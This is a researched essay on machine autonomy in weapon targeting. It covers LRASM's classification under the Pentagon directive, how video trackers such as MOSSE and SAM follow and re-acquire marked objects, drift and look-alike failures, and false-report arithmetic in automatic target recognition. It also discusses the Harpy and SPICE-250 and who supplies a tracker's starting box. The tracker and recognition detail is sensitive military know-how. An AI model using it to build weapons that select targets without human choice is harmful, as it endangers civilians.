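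LRASM also fits the acquisition-basket clause badly. The clause was written for weapons whose crews try to keep everything but the target out of the basket, and LRASM is attractive because its crew can do this less thoroughly. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the Navy command that buys the weapon, explains that the missile's "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" let it find specific targets from "less-precise target cueing data". Less precise data means a bigger basket, probably with more ships in it, and the seeker must reject all but one. To call the missile semi-autonomous, the Pentagon has to rely on the more general part of its definition, which allows a machine to identify potential targets as long as an operator has selected the one to be attacked.

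So the label depends on what the crew give the missile. *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a missile launched against a target ship and guiding toward an "initial target cue". In a later report, DOT&E says the missile flies to an initial point and then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target. The cue might represent one known destroyer, which the missile has to find again. It might represent a known flotilla, in which case the missile chooses which ship to hit and is still semi-autonomous under the directive. Or it might represent a patch of sea where some enemy warship is likely to be, in which case the missile would be selecting a target by class, which is autonomous under the 2023 glossary. The public descriptions of the missile are compatible with all three.

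Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, reached a similar view when two colleagues disagreed about LRASM. In a 2014 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, she argued that both were right, because a person preselects the targets and the missile then selects among them. She still questioned whether the missile may attack anything it finds in its search area or only ships identified in advance, and how large that area may be. If the area came to look like the entire Pacific, she wrote, talk of meaningful control would be in trouble. The 2023 directive partly addresses her concern by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within an area and time that match the commander's intentions, though it sets no numerical limit on the area.

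Gubrud's proposals are closer to the Pentagon's current wording than the tone of the dispute suggests. He wanted to forbid autonomous weapons from seeking "generic target classes", and eight years later the directive's new definition of a target group also excluded classes. Gubrud and the Pentagon still disagree about whether to trust the Pentagon's assurance that crews will use LRASM only against ships they have selected. Gubrud would rather have an encrypted record of each human decision and the data used to make it.

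Little public evidence shows how well the missile tells one ship from another. In its report on 2024, DOT&E found that LRASM 1.1 could hit its target under benign test conditions, but that the data were insufficient to judge its effectiveness in combat. The Navy was already working on a successor, the C-3, with an updated library of enemy ships. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) puts the C-3's range at about 1,000 miles, compared with 580 for the previous version, and reports that the missile will use AI to tell targets apart. A longer flight gives the target more time to move, which leaves more of the sorting to the seeker unless someone updates the cue on the way.

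## How an object tracker follows what a person has marked

Manufacturers publish little about the trackers inside their missiles, but academic researchers have published much about ordinary video trackers, including code and test results. They call the field single-object tracking, and its trackers have to follow whatever someone marks, whether a rabbit, a wheel or a patch of road.

Suppose someone films a park road from a footbridge and wants software to follow one cyclist, a woman in a red jacket. They draw a box around her in the first frame. This box is the seed, and in the standard set-up it is the only thing a person contributes. For the tracker in *SUMO* (2026), it consists of four numbers, which give the centre of the box, its width and its height. The user supplies them once, at the start. (Software can also supply the seed, which a later section covers.)

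The tracker then repeats much the same steps as the Javelin's. It stores a description of what is inside the box. In the next frame, it scores each place near the cyclist's last position by how well it matches that description, then moves the box to the highest-scoring place. Many trackers then update the description with the new view of her.

Here too, the tracker does not need to identify what it is following. GOT-10k, a widely used collection of test videos, checks for this. *UTPTrack* (2026) explains that none of the object classes in GOT-10k's test videos appear in its training videos, so a tracker has to follow kinds of objects it was not trained on.

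### A correlation filter from 2010

*Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) introduced the MOSSE ("minimum output sum of squared error") tracker. Newer trackers have long outperformed it. *Correlation Filters for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Based Aerial Tracking* (2020) notes that MOSSE works only in greyscale and performs poorly when the target's size changes a lot. But the whole method takes only a few lines of algebra, and later trackers kept the same basic loop.

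A filter here is a grid of numbers. The tracker lays it over one part of the picture, multiplies each number by the brightness beneath it and adds the results to get a score. It repeats this at every position to make a map of scores. Ideally, the map is flat except for one sharp peak at the cyclist.

MOSSE needs examples to build such a filter but has only one marked frame, so it makes eight slightly distorted copies of the area around the cyclist. For each copy, it draws the map that the filter should produce, with a small bell-shaped peak at her centre. It then uses the filter whose maps come closest to these ideal maps.

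Finding it is easier after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Sliding the filter across the picture then becomes a single multiplication for each wave pattern. Let Fᵢ be the transform of the i-th example, Gᵢ the transform of its ideal map and H the filter in the form that multiplies the picture. MOSSE looks for the H that makes this total error as small as possible:

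Σ |Fᵢ · H − Gᵢ|²

Each wave pattern has its own entry in H, so the entries can be worked out separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

H = Σ (Gᵢ · F̄ᵢ) / Σ (Fᵢ · F̄ᵢ)

The bar marks the complex conjugate, and the division is entry by entry. The top line measures how consistently a wave pattern lines up with the desired peak, and the bottom line measures how strong that pattern is in the examples. A strong pattern gets a small weight if it gives little indication of where the cyclist is. Because the formula needs no trial and error, MOSSE could process 669 frames a second on a laptop of the time.

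The cyclist soon turns a corner and looks different. After each frame, MOSSE therefore draws a new ideal peak at the place where it has just found her and blends the result into the filter:

Aᵢ = η · Gᵢ · F̄ᵢ + (1 − η) · Aᵢ₋₁

Bᵢ = η · Fᵢ · F̄ᵢ + (1 − η) · Bᵢ₋₁

H = Aᵢ / Bᵢ

The learning rate, η, is the weight of the newest frame. Bolme and colleagues used one eighth. At that rate, the frame the person marked carries less than 2 percent of the weight after 30 frames, or about a second of ordinary video. From then on, the filter consists almost entirely of views the tracker picked out itself.

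MOSSE also has a warning sign, the peak-to-sidelobe ratio. The tracker takes the highest score on the map, subtracts the average of the scores away from the peak (the sidelobe) and divides by their standard deviation:

PSR = (peak − mean of sidelobe) / standard deviation of sidelobe

If the peak is 0.90 and the other scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the ratio is about 29. If a van then covers most of the cyclist and the peak falls to 0.23, the ratio drops to 7. Bolme and colleagues found the ratio usually lay between 20 and 60, and a value of around 7 meant something was blocking the target or tracking had failed. At such a low ratio, the tracker can stop updating the filter and resume if a strong peak returns.

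They tried the method on seven videos of cars, toys and faces, and judged by eye whether the tracker was still on its target. Every failure came with a low ratio. That is encouraging, but seven videos is a small sample, and the ratio measures only how clearly one place stands out from the rest. If the cyclist is still behind the van when a second rider in a red jacket comes out, the ratio could be as high as before.

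### What later trackers store

After MOSSE, researchers replaced the filter with neural networks. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025) trace the main steps in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*. Siamese trackers are named for their two identical networks. One processes the patch that the person marked, the other processes the area to search, and the tracker finds where their outputs match best. The networks learn from many videos beforehand, so the tracker does not have to learn while it runs. Early versions kept the patch from the first frame, so it could not gradually fill with background. However, they often confused the target with similar things nearby, and they searched only a small area, which made it hard to find the target again after something had completely blocked it from view.

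Transformer trackers use a technique called attention to compare every part of the stored patch with every part of the search area. Some also update the patch from recent frames, which helps when the cyclist turns around, but the tracker's mistakes can again end up in the patch.

The current generation grew out of SAM 2, a video model that Meta released in 2024. A user clicks on the cyclist or draws a box around her, and the model traces her outline and follows it through the video. It stores the marked frame and the six most recent frames, each with an outline. It keeps the marked frame permanently, whereas in MOSSE that frame's influence is almost gone after a second. For each new frame, SAM 2 draws three candidate outlines, estimates the accuracy of each and outputs the one with the highest estimate.

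Much of the research since then has been about which frames to store. SAM 2's successor, SAM 3, filters out frames in which the target seems to be hidden. In *SAM3RL*, Čížek, Straka and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network by trial and error to choose which stored frame to discard, rewarding it for accurate outlines. The network outperformed the hand-written rules on most tests, but it had no written criterion, so they had to observe its behaviour to work out what it was doing. Among other things, it stored more frames when the target moved or changed its appearance.

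They also found a bug in SAM 3's published code. When the software processed several videos in a row, it sometimes stored an outline left over from the previous video as the mark for the new one. The tracker then lost its target from the start, even though a person had marked the right object. Fixing the bug raised SAM 3's score on one test of long videos from 71.4 to 77.1.

### Drift, occlusion and look-alikes

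Trackers drift mostly because they learn from their own output. MOSSE drifted most often when an object turned. As the cyclist turns, the point the filter follows moves toward her edge, until half the box contains road. The filter adapts to this image, and when she turns back, it may settle on a different part of her or stay with the road. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2017) attributed such drift to noisy updates and the lack of any long-term record of the target in *Adaptive Correlation Filters with Long-Term and Short-Term Memory for Object Tracking*.

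SAM 2 keeps a permanent record of the target, but it can still drift. *SENTRY* (Alansari, Michael and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens mainly because SAM 2 chooses the outline with the highest estimated accuracy and stores it without checking that it fits the previous few frames. If that outline is wrong, it then influences the next one.

This gets worse when something blocks the view of the target, which is called occlusion. SAM 2 stores every frame, including those that show only the side of the van. At 30 frames a second, once the cyclist has been hidden for a fifth of a second, none of the six slots for recent frames contains her, and only the marked frame still shows her. If she has taken off her jacket since then, that frame may be a poor guide to how she looks now.

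Look-alikes, which researchers call distractors, are another major cause of failure. Videnović and colleagues noticed that shortly before SAM 2 jumps to a look-alike, the look-alike often already appears in one of the two outlines that SAM 2 rejected. In the cyclist's case, the software would have outlined both riders while still following the right one. Their tracker stores such frames and labels the second rider as background, so it has examples of what the target is not. On a set of videos full of look-alikes, this raised SAM 2's score from 64.9 to 69.4. When Čížek and colleagues tried the same idea with SAM 3, the gain shrank to less than half a point, because SAM 3 was already better at these videos.

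Alansari and colleagues' software also outlines objects all over the frame, without reference to the target, and keeps those that resemble what the person marked. It follows each candidate backward through the last ten frames and selects the one whose path best matches the target's. If none fits, it moves the last outline to the position predicted from the target's motion, so the tracker briefly reports a position for a target it has not found in the current frame.

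### Choosing again after a loss

After the cyclist disappears behind the van, a tracker can find her by searching near her last position if she comes out nearby, but it has to search the whole picture if she comes out at the far end of the road. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *VPTracker* that searching everywhere makes a tracker more robust and less likely to drift, but exposes it to more distractions.

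A tracker that searches the whole picture works like a detector, but it looks for things that resemble one marked object instead of a learned class such as bicycles. It accepts the best candidate if its score is high enough. *EdgeDAM* (2026), for example, describes a tracker built on a detector that works for any category of object. The tracker identifies the target again by comparing what the detector finds with stored views.

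In most trackers, the detector is harder to pick out. *The Second Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2024 Challenge Results*, by Kristan, Matas and colleagues, describes the 2024 edition of the VOT challenge, an annual competition for trackers. Each of the 18 valid entries used a single network both to follow the target from frame to frame and to find it again after a loss. A manufacturer could not remove re-acquisition from such a tracker by deleting one component.

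Re-acquisition is closer to selection, in Sari's sense, than frame-to-frame tracking is. The cyclist can move only a short distance between frames, so the tracker can identify her mainly by her position. After she has been behind a van for ten seconds, position is a much weaker clue, and the tracker has to rely mainly on appearance. It may have several riders to choose from, and no person takes part in the choice.

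When a tracker switches to the wrong rider, one could argue that the person who marked the target had already made the choice and the software merely carried it out badly, as when a Javelin jumps to the wrong tank. This argument is good if the marked rider is the only one in red, but much weaker if she belongs to a club whose members all wear the same jacket. The tracker's description then fits every member, and if she stays out of sight, the software may pick another. The strength of the argument therefore depends on who else is on the road, just as an Exocet's choice of ship depended on what was in its acquisition basket.

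This complicates lock-on before launch, which looked like the easy case. If a missile's tracker can search for a lost target, then after each loss the missile briefly works like one that locks on after launch. The crew will not have checked the new lock, even if they checked the original carefully.

Losses are common in ordinary video. Of the 341 targets in the 2024 competition, 168 left the picture and came back at least once. Those targets had a median of three absences and a maximum of 23. The median absence lasted 18 frames, a little over half a second. Even so, after a person marked a target once at the start of a clip, the machine often re-acquired it several times.

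A tracker can report that the target is absent instead of always picking something. A person is then left to mark the target again. Trackers differ greatly in how often they report an absence.

### How often trackers lose or swap the target

The 2024 competition is unusually informative because it separates two kinds of failure. While the target is visible, a tracker can wrongly report it as absent, or it can follow something else. The competition also counts how often a tracker notices that the target really has gone. Four of the entries show the range that Kristan and colleagues found:

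| Tracker | On the target, when visible | On something else, when target visible | Wrongly reported absent | Real absences noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3_Track (winner) | 88.9% | 4.1% | 7.0% | 78.1% |
| tapall_ai | 71.2% | 4.0% | 24.9% | 89.4% |
| LoRAT | 78.4% | 20.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| STARK_SAM_HQ | 68.3% | 30.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The figures are shares of frames. LoRAT stayed on its target more often than tapall_ai did, but when it failed, it almost always followed something else. When tapall_ai failed, it usually reported that it had lost the target. LoRAT's behaviour might be preferable for a sports broadcast, where a wrong guess does little harm. For a weapon, a tracker that reports losing its target is much safer than one that follows the wrong object.

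LoRAT was not the only tracker with this problem. Eleven of the 18 entries detected less than 2 percent of real absences, so they nearly always marked something else when the target was gone. The winner did so in about a fifth of the frames without the target. The competition's results don't show how often a tracker switched from one cyclist to another, because the scoring counts switching to a second target and drifting onto the background as the same failure.

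Later results are better, though the improvement has slowed. The competition's main score, called quality, combines the accuracy of the outlines with the handling of absences, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the same 144 videos, the 2023 winner scored 63.6 and the 2024 winner 72.2. By October 2026, the tracker that Čížek and colleagues built had reached 76.9. The 2026 edition added more videos, and 92 percent of its entries derived from the SAM family. The scores that Čížek and colleagues report for SAM 3 and for their own version, SAM3RL, vary a good deal between tests:

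| Test | What it contains | Average length | SAM 3 | SAM3RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOT-10k | short clips of many kinds of object | 13 seconds | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| LaSOT | longer clips, one target each | 82 seconds | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| VOTS2026 | look-alikes, occlusions, targets that leave and return | 62 seconds | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| VOT-LT2022 | targets absent for long periods | 112 seconds | 62.8 | 68.3 |
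| MOSEv2 | crowds, small objects, bad light, frequent disappearances | 31 seconds | 59.8 | 60.9 |

Each test has its own scoring formula, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. The larger gaps fit what the videos contain, as trackers do well on short clips and much worse when targets vanish or have many look-alikes. Each target in MOSEv2 has an average of 13.6 similar objects around it, according to *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework* (2025). Not every tracker has caught up with SAM 3. *Continuous Token-Level Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for Visual Object Tracking* (2026) presents a new tracker that outputs boxes and scored 77.5 on GOT-10k.

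Speed also matters, because a slow tracker misses frames. *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025) describes a new real-time version of the competition, in which frames arrive 20 times a second whether or not the tracker has finished processing the previous one. Čížek and colleagues found that the real-time condition cut SAM 3's score from 73.4 to 69.1, while their own tracker lost less than two points.

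Tracking objects in drone video is harder in some respects because the camera moves and objects on the ground look small. Small objects were a problem even in the general tests. *Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Tracking-Enhanced Prompt* (2026), which describes the winning entry in a competition based on MOSEv2, names tiny targets as one of the main obstacles because trackers lose them in the background or confuse them with similar objects.

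VisDrone2018 is a common test of tracking from drones, with crowded urban and rural scenes in which objects are often occluded. The tracker in *Dual-branch Distilled Transformer for Efficient Asymmetric UAV Tracking* (2026) led the lightweight trackers in its comparison with a success score of 65.6 percent. As *Search Multilayer Perceptron-Based Fusion for Efficient and Accurate Siamese Tracking* (2026) explains, this kind of score is the share of frames in which the tracker's box overlaps the true one sufficiently, averaged over lenient and strict standards of overlap. Two trackers that would perform very differently in a weapon could therefore both score about 66, one by keeping a slightly loose box around the right car in every frame, and the other by keeping a perfect box around it for two thirds of the video and following the wrong car for the rest.

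Tracking one aircraft from another is harder still. *AE-UAV* (2026) tested trackers on drones filmed from other drones, using cameras that record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Success scores ranged from 33 to 60 percent. The best tracker scored only 47 percent when the two drones flew toward each other.

These tests all use recorded video, so a tracker's mistakes do not affect what the camera sees next. *Towards 360° Embodied UAV Tracking Without Turning* (2026) uses a more realistic test in which a drone has to follow the target. A run fails if, for 15 frames in a row, the target is out of view or the drone is too close to or too far from it. This detects a drone that loses the cyclist, but it could miss a tracker that switches to a friend riding beside her, because the cyclist would still be in view at about the right distance.

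## Automatic target recognition

A tracker cannot start until it gets a box around its target, but a recognizer can start without one because it searches for anything that fits a stored description of a class of objects, such as howitzers. It can therefore pick out a howitzer that nobody on the launching side has seen.

Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For decades, the software compared sensor data with a library of stored target signatures. It used simple criteria: shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. It could not add a new kind of target to its library during a mission.

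Newer recognizers learn their descriptions of targets from examples. A developer shows a neural network many labelled pictures, and the network adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. The developer doesn't have to write down what a howitzer looks like, but the description the network learns is hard for people to read. In 2017 SIPRI found that developers still used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, partly because they could not predict how it would react to unfamiliar input. In 2019 an Israeli company announced a bomb that used machine learning to recognize targets.

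### From a warm shape to a particular howitzer

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, treats the task as detection followed by classification. The categories can be as broad as "vehicle" or as narrow as one model of howitzer.

Identifying a particular object takes more than classifying it. Suppose the crew want the howitzer that shelled a village this morning, and the enemy has a dozen of the same model. Even a perfect classifier cannot distinguish the one that fired from the other eleven. The crew need other information, such as where the gun was an hour ago. A classifier also cannot distinguish one army's howitzers from the other's if both use the same model.

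A recognizer gives each candidate a score, often between 0 and 1, and reports those above a threshold. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, used a threshold of 0.35 for a ready-made detector that drew boxes around vehicles. The researchers could accept a low threshold because they checked the boxes by eye afterwards, and a mistake would only have spoiled a training picture.

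The choice of confidence threshold matters much more when a weapon acts on the report, because a wrong report can then kill someone. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari includes setting this threshold among the tasks that people complete before launch. An engineer at the factory or an officer planning a mission could set it.

### Why half the reports can be wrong

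In another invented case, a loitering munition searches a district containing 1,000 objects of roughly the right size, 10 of which are enemy howitzers. Its recognizer finds 95 percent of the howitzers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990 objects. On average, it detects 9.5 howitzers and flags 9.9 other objects, so about half of its detections are false.

This seems odd for software that is right about 99 percent of the tractors and lorries. But those outnumber the howitzers by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces as many reports as a high success rate among the howitzers. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are valid targets, *d* the share of valid targets that the recognizer finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

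share of reports that are correct = *p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Engineers call this share precision, and they call *d* recall. In the example, recall is 95 percent and precision is 49 percent.

Raising the threshold removes wrong reports but also loses some howitzers. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other two use invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Howitzers found, of 10 | Other objects flagged, of 990 | Total reports | Share wrong |
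|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 49.5 (5%) | 59 | 83% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 9.9 (1%) | 19 | 51% |
| High | 8.0 | 1.0 (0.1%) | 9 | 11% |

The right threshold depends on the purpose. An analyst with time to check 59 pictures might prefer the low threshold, which misses almost nothing. A munition with one warhead needs to find only one howitzer, so the targets missed at the high threshold usually matter little. But in a district with few targets, the munition may run out of fuel before anything scores high enough.

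The share of wrong reports depends on where the weapon is as well as on the threshold. With the middle setting, about 9 percent of the reports would be wrong if 100 of the 1,000 objects were howitzers, but 91 percent would be wrong if only one were. An officer who requires a score of 0.95 has therefore not ensured that 95 percent of the strikes will hit howitzers. As with the acquisition basket, the result depends partly on what else is in the area, which the software does not control.

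The arithmetic also makes the machine look better than it is, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly. A recognizer that mistakes one kind of tractor for a howitzer will probably do so repeatedly, so it could do well in one valley and badly in the next, where the farmers own that tractor. A person who reviewed all 19 reports could reject the wrong ones if the pictures were clear enough and the person did not simply trust the machine.

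### Harpy: a library of radar signals

The Harpy avoids some of these problems because it detects its targets by their radar transmissions. An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and tractors do not emit similar signals.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began work on the Harpy in the 1980s. Watts and Bode (2023) describe how it works in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. A crew programs a loitering area and launches the weapon from a canister, often on a truck. The Harpy flies to the area and circles, scanning for certain radio frequencies. If it finds a match, it dives on the radar emitting the signal. If the radar shuts down before impact, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling.

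The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, whereas HARM, an American missile that also attacks air-defence sites, detonates about four and a half minutes after launch. The manufacturer's more recent figure for the Harpy's endurance, which Watts and Bode repeat, is nine hours.

Before the Harpy is launched, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, collect the radar signatures for its library, set how close a match must be and choose the area. The weapon then gathers signals, decides whether they match the library and selects one transmitter. IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where any target is, so it may be launched before anyone has selected a particular radar. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure, calls it "a fully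 autonomous and independent weapon system".

Sari nevertheless considers the machine's share of the work modest, for two reasons. The Harpy recognises its target by the hostile emission, the feature that defines the target class, so it does not have to assess anything else about the object. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track a target for long.

The first reason is persuasive only if the library contains signals that nobody but the enemy transmits. A signature identifies the type of radar but not its owner. If a neighbouring country used the same model across the border, its radar would match too, and only the limits on the search area would protect it. The signal also contains no information about the radar's surroundings. SIPRI found that no targeting system then in service could detect whether civilians were near its target.

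Later versions of the Harpy can involve an operator in target selection. The Harpy NG can start with a target that an operator has designated. If it cannot find that target, it can attack a secondary one or ditch in a set area, depending on how the crew have programmed it, according to Watts and Bode. The Mini Harpy adds a camera to the radar seeker. When the seeker picks up a signal, the camera can turn toward the source so that an operator can inspect it and approve the attack. IAI also offers the Mini Harpy with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option".

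### SPICE-250: learned target types

The SPICE-250, from the Israeli company Rafael, is a gliding bomb with a range of 100 kilometres and a camera in its nose. Hughes explains in *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability* that the bomb's older method of finding a target is to compare the live picture with reference data stored for that mission. This method does not use classes. It works for a fixed target, such as a building, because the surroundings are still there when the bomb arrives.

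A vehicle may have driven away, so the bomb must be able to recognise the vehicle itself. In June 2019 Rafael announced that it had successfully tested this capability. Valpolini (2019) reports in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* that the pilot chooses a target type in flight and allocates a target to each bomb. After release, each bomb navigates to the area, switches to target recognition and homes in on its assigned target, with or without a person supervising.

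C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) adds details from Gideon Weiss, a Rafael marketing manager. People load three-dimensional models of the targets before the mission, and the bomb then distinguishes, for example, a target convoy from vehicles it has learned to ignore. A data link lets the crew abort the attack or change the target until a few seconds before impact. Weiss also said that recognition is more reliable when the training data better represent the real target.

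The reporters asked whether the bomb would pick a secondary target if it could not find the one a human had selected. Weiss replied that this depended on "user-defined policies and rules of engagement", and that users also define the recognition probabilities. C4ISRNET reported that Rafael might add automatic selection of a secondary target if enough customers wanted it, so the 2019 version apparently lacked this feature. Egozi's *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael's Precision Strike Reach* describes a later variant with a small jet engine for longer range.

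Sari uses the SPICE-250 as the model for a hypothetical weapon with more freedom. A crew send it to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions they do not know. It classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates and chooses among them. The table compares the three cases:

| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 as Rafael describes it | Sari's hypothetical weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
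| Decide which classes are lawful targets | People | People | People |
| Supply the signatures, models or examples | People | People | People |
| Set the required match | People | People | People |
| Choose where to send the weapon | People | People | People |
| Choose the individual object | Weapon | Pilot | Weapon |
| Recognise it on arrival | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |

The last two columns have the same entry for recognition and differ in only one other row. In Rafael's version, the bomb uses its recognizer to find a target that the pilot has already chosen, much as a missile with lock-on after launch does. In Sari's version, the bomb uses the same kind of recognizer to select a target. Sari observes that the SPICE-250's design lets the operator move the boundary between human selection and machine tracking.

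The hypothetical weapon can also fail in more ways than the Harpy. It classifies vehicles by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target. It also has to track the chosen vehicle until impact, and the tracker may drift or switch to a similar-looking vehicle. Sari raises the concern that a weapon that adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds would no longer simply be applying a description that people had approved. Weiss described a more limited form of learning, in which pictures recorded during earlier launches would be used in later training.

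### New places, bad weather and camouflage

Neither IAI's brochure nor Rafael's announcement gives an error rate, so the best public evidence comes from researchers who test detectors on pictures. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, reports that detectors often get worse when the weather, surroundings or objects differ from those in their training pictures. This happens even with large general-purpose models. Military detectors are especially prone to it because their developers often cannot collect enough varied pictures.

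Most of these studies report mean average precision, or mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector scores well if it finds the objects, classifies them correctly, draws tight boxes around them and assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. An mAP of 57 does not mean 57 percent of the answers are right, so the figure can't be used directly in the howitzer example. It is useful for comparing one detector's performance under two conditions.

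To test the effect of camouflage, Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then tested it on the seven types for which they could find camouflaged pictures. It scored 86.6 on 190 pictures without camouflage and 56.8 on 303 with it. Foliage lowered the score the most, to 54.1, followed by netting, to 60.4. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its outline mostly intact, lowered it only to 75.4.

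The vehicles remained clearly visible in most of these pictures, which were mainly close-ups taken from the ground. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The seven types included the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90, so an error could mean mistaking one army's tank for another's. When the team used image-editing software to add camouflage to some training pictures, the score rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. They tested only one detector on a small set of pictures from the web, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

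A change of setting can reduce performance even more. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared images from three collections of drone footage. The detector only had to find vehicles, not identify their type. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on a fifth, which drones filmed from 5 to 20 metres up instead of mostly 40 to 120.

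Height, viewing angle and scenery all changed in the fifth collection, so the result does not isolate the effect of terrain. But when Eker and colleagues added real infrared training pictures from the new settings, the two lower scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. An army that expects to fight in a particular place can therefore improve its recognizer by training it on pictures from there. Developers who cannot get such pictures may generate them instead. The instructions for the image captions in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) call for conditions including desert sand, snow, fog and dust storms.

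A trial in one place may not show which of two recognizers is better. *SULAND v2* (2026), which tests detectors of landmines lying on the ground, found that the detectors' ranking changed when conditions differed from those in training. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

Weather has mixed effects on detection. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) includes results for an older detector on an unaltered vehicle. The detector scored 92 at noon, 79 in fog and 94 in rain, on a more lenient scale than mAP. Infrared detection also gets worse in some conditions. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that one detector missed 31 percent of drones in ordinary cases but 70 percent in those labelled "TC". In this field, that usually stands for thermal crossover, when an object is about as warm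 as its background, which is much the same trouble the Maverick's crews had in the desert forty years earlier.

Decoys and disguises can make a recognizer wrong even when it works as intended. If a dummy howitzer looks enough like a real one, a high score is the correct output for that picture. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied the reverse case, in which an attacker disguises an unmanned boat as a harmless one. A physical disguise could get past both a camera that classifies boats and a radar that only checks whether something is there.

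Reifschneider therefore added a check on movement. A test based on closing speed caught 94 to 95 percent of boats that posed as pleasure craft and headed straight for the defended site at 15 to 20 knots. A second test, based only on the boat's own speed, caught 12 percent of them, though it helped against boats that approached at an angle. Together, the tests wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of harmless traffic and 12.3 percent of real pleasure craft. At the latter rate, a harbour with 200 pleasure craft and one disguised attacker would produce about 25 false alarms and at most one correct one.

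## Who chooses the tracker's starting point

An engineer can feed a recognizer's boxes straight to a tracker, so that the machine finds, marks and follows an object without anyone touching the screen. Whether a person selected the target therefore depends on where the first box came from.

### Two cameras that follow a runner

Suppose a company sells a camera on a motorised stand that keeps a runner in the picture as she goes round a track. In version A, the user watches the video on a phone and taps the runner, and a small program draws a box around her. In version B, a detector looks for people as soon as the camera starts, and the box with the highest score goes to the tracker. Everything after that is the same:

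```
Version A:  user taps a runner     ->  box around her      ->  tracker  ->  camera turns
Version B:  detector finds people  ->  box with top score  ->  tracker  ->  camera turns
```

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ClickTrack*, write a tracker as a function:

b₁, …, bₙ = T(S, b₀)

S is the video, b₀ is the starting box, and b₁ to bₙ are the boxes that the tracker T gives for the later frames. b₀ contains no information about whether the tap or the detector produced it. If both produce the same box in the same frame, the two cameras will film the rest of the race identically.

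Swapping the source takes little work. Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to start a tracker with a single click, so they trained a model, R, that turns the clicked point, p₀, into a box:

b₁, …, bₙ = T(S, R(p₀))

The model required no changes to the tracker, and it can supply the starting box for any tracker that needs one. A detector can supply the box instead.

Wang and colleagues preferred a click to a hand-drawn box because objects in live video move while the user is drawing. Even a box drawn in five frames, a sixth of a second of ordinary video, may be inaccurate enough to hurt the tracking. A click is quicker but ambiguous. A click on a car's licence plate, for example, doesn't show whether to follow the plate or the whole car, so they let the user add a word such as "car". In version A, then, the user chooses the object, but a model usually determines its boundary.

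They also considered starting the tracker from a detector and saw two problems. A detector returns several boxes, so someone still has to pick one, and if it misses an object, the user cannot mark that object at all. Version B avoids the first problem by taking the box with the highest score. But a high score only means that the box strongly matches the detector's model of a person. That box may well contain whoever is closest to the camera, even if a parent wants to track their daughter in lane six.

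### From a free click to no prompt

The company could also build something between the two versions. Suppose the parent wants to film her daughter in a race with thirty runners.

When she can click anywhere in the picture, she decides which object the camera follows. She can choose anything in view, including a hurdle or a runner the detector has missed.

Users often miss a moving runner when they click, so the company might make each click snap to the nearest person the detector has found, which improves most clicks. But the parent can then mark only people the detector has found, and if another girl half hides her daughter, the click may snap to the other girl. The parent still decides roughly where the target is, and she can correct a bad snap if the screen shows it in time.

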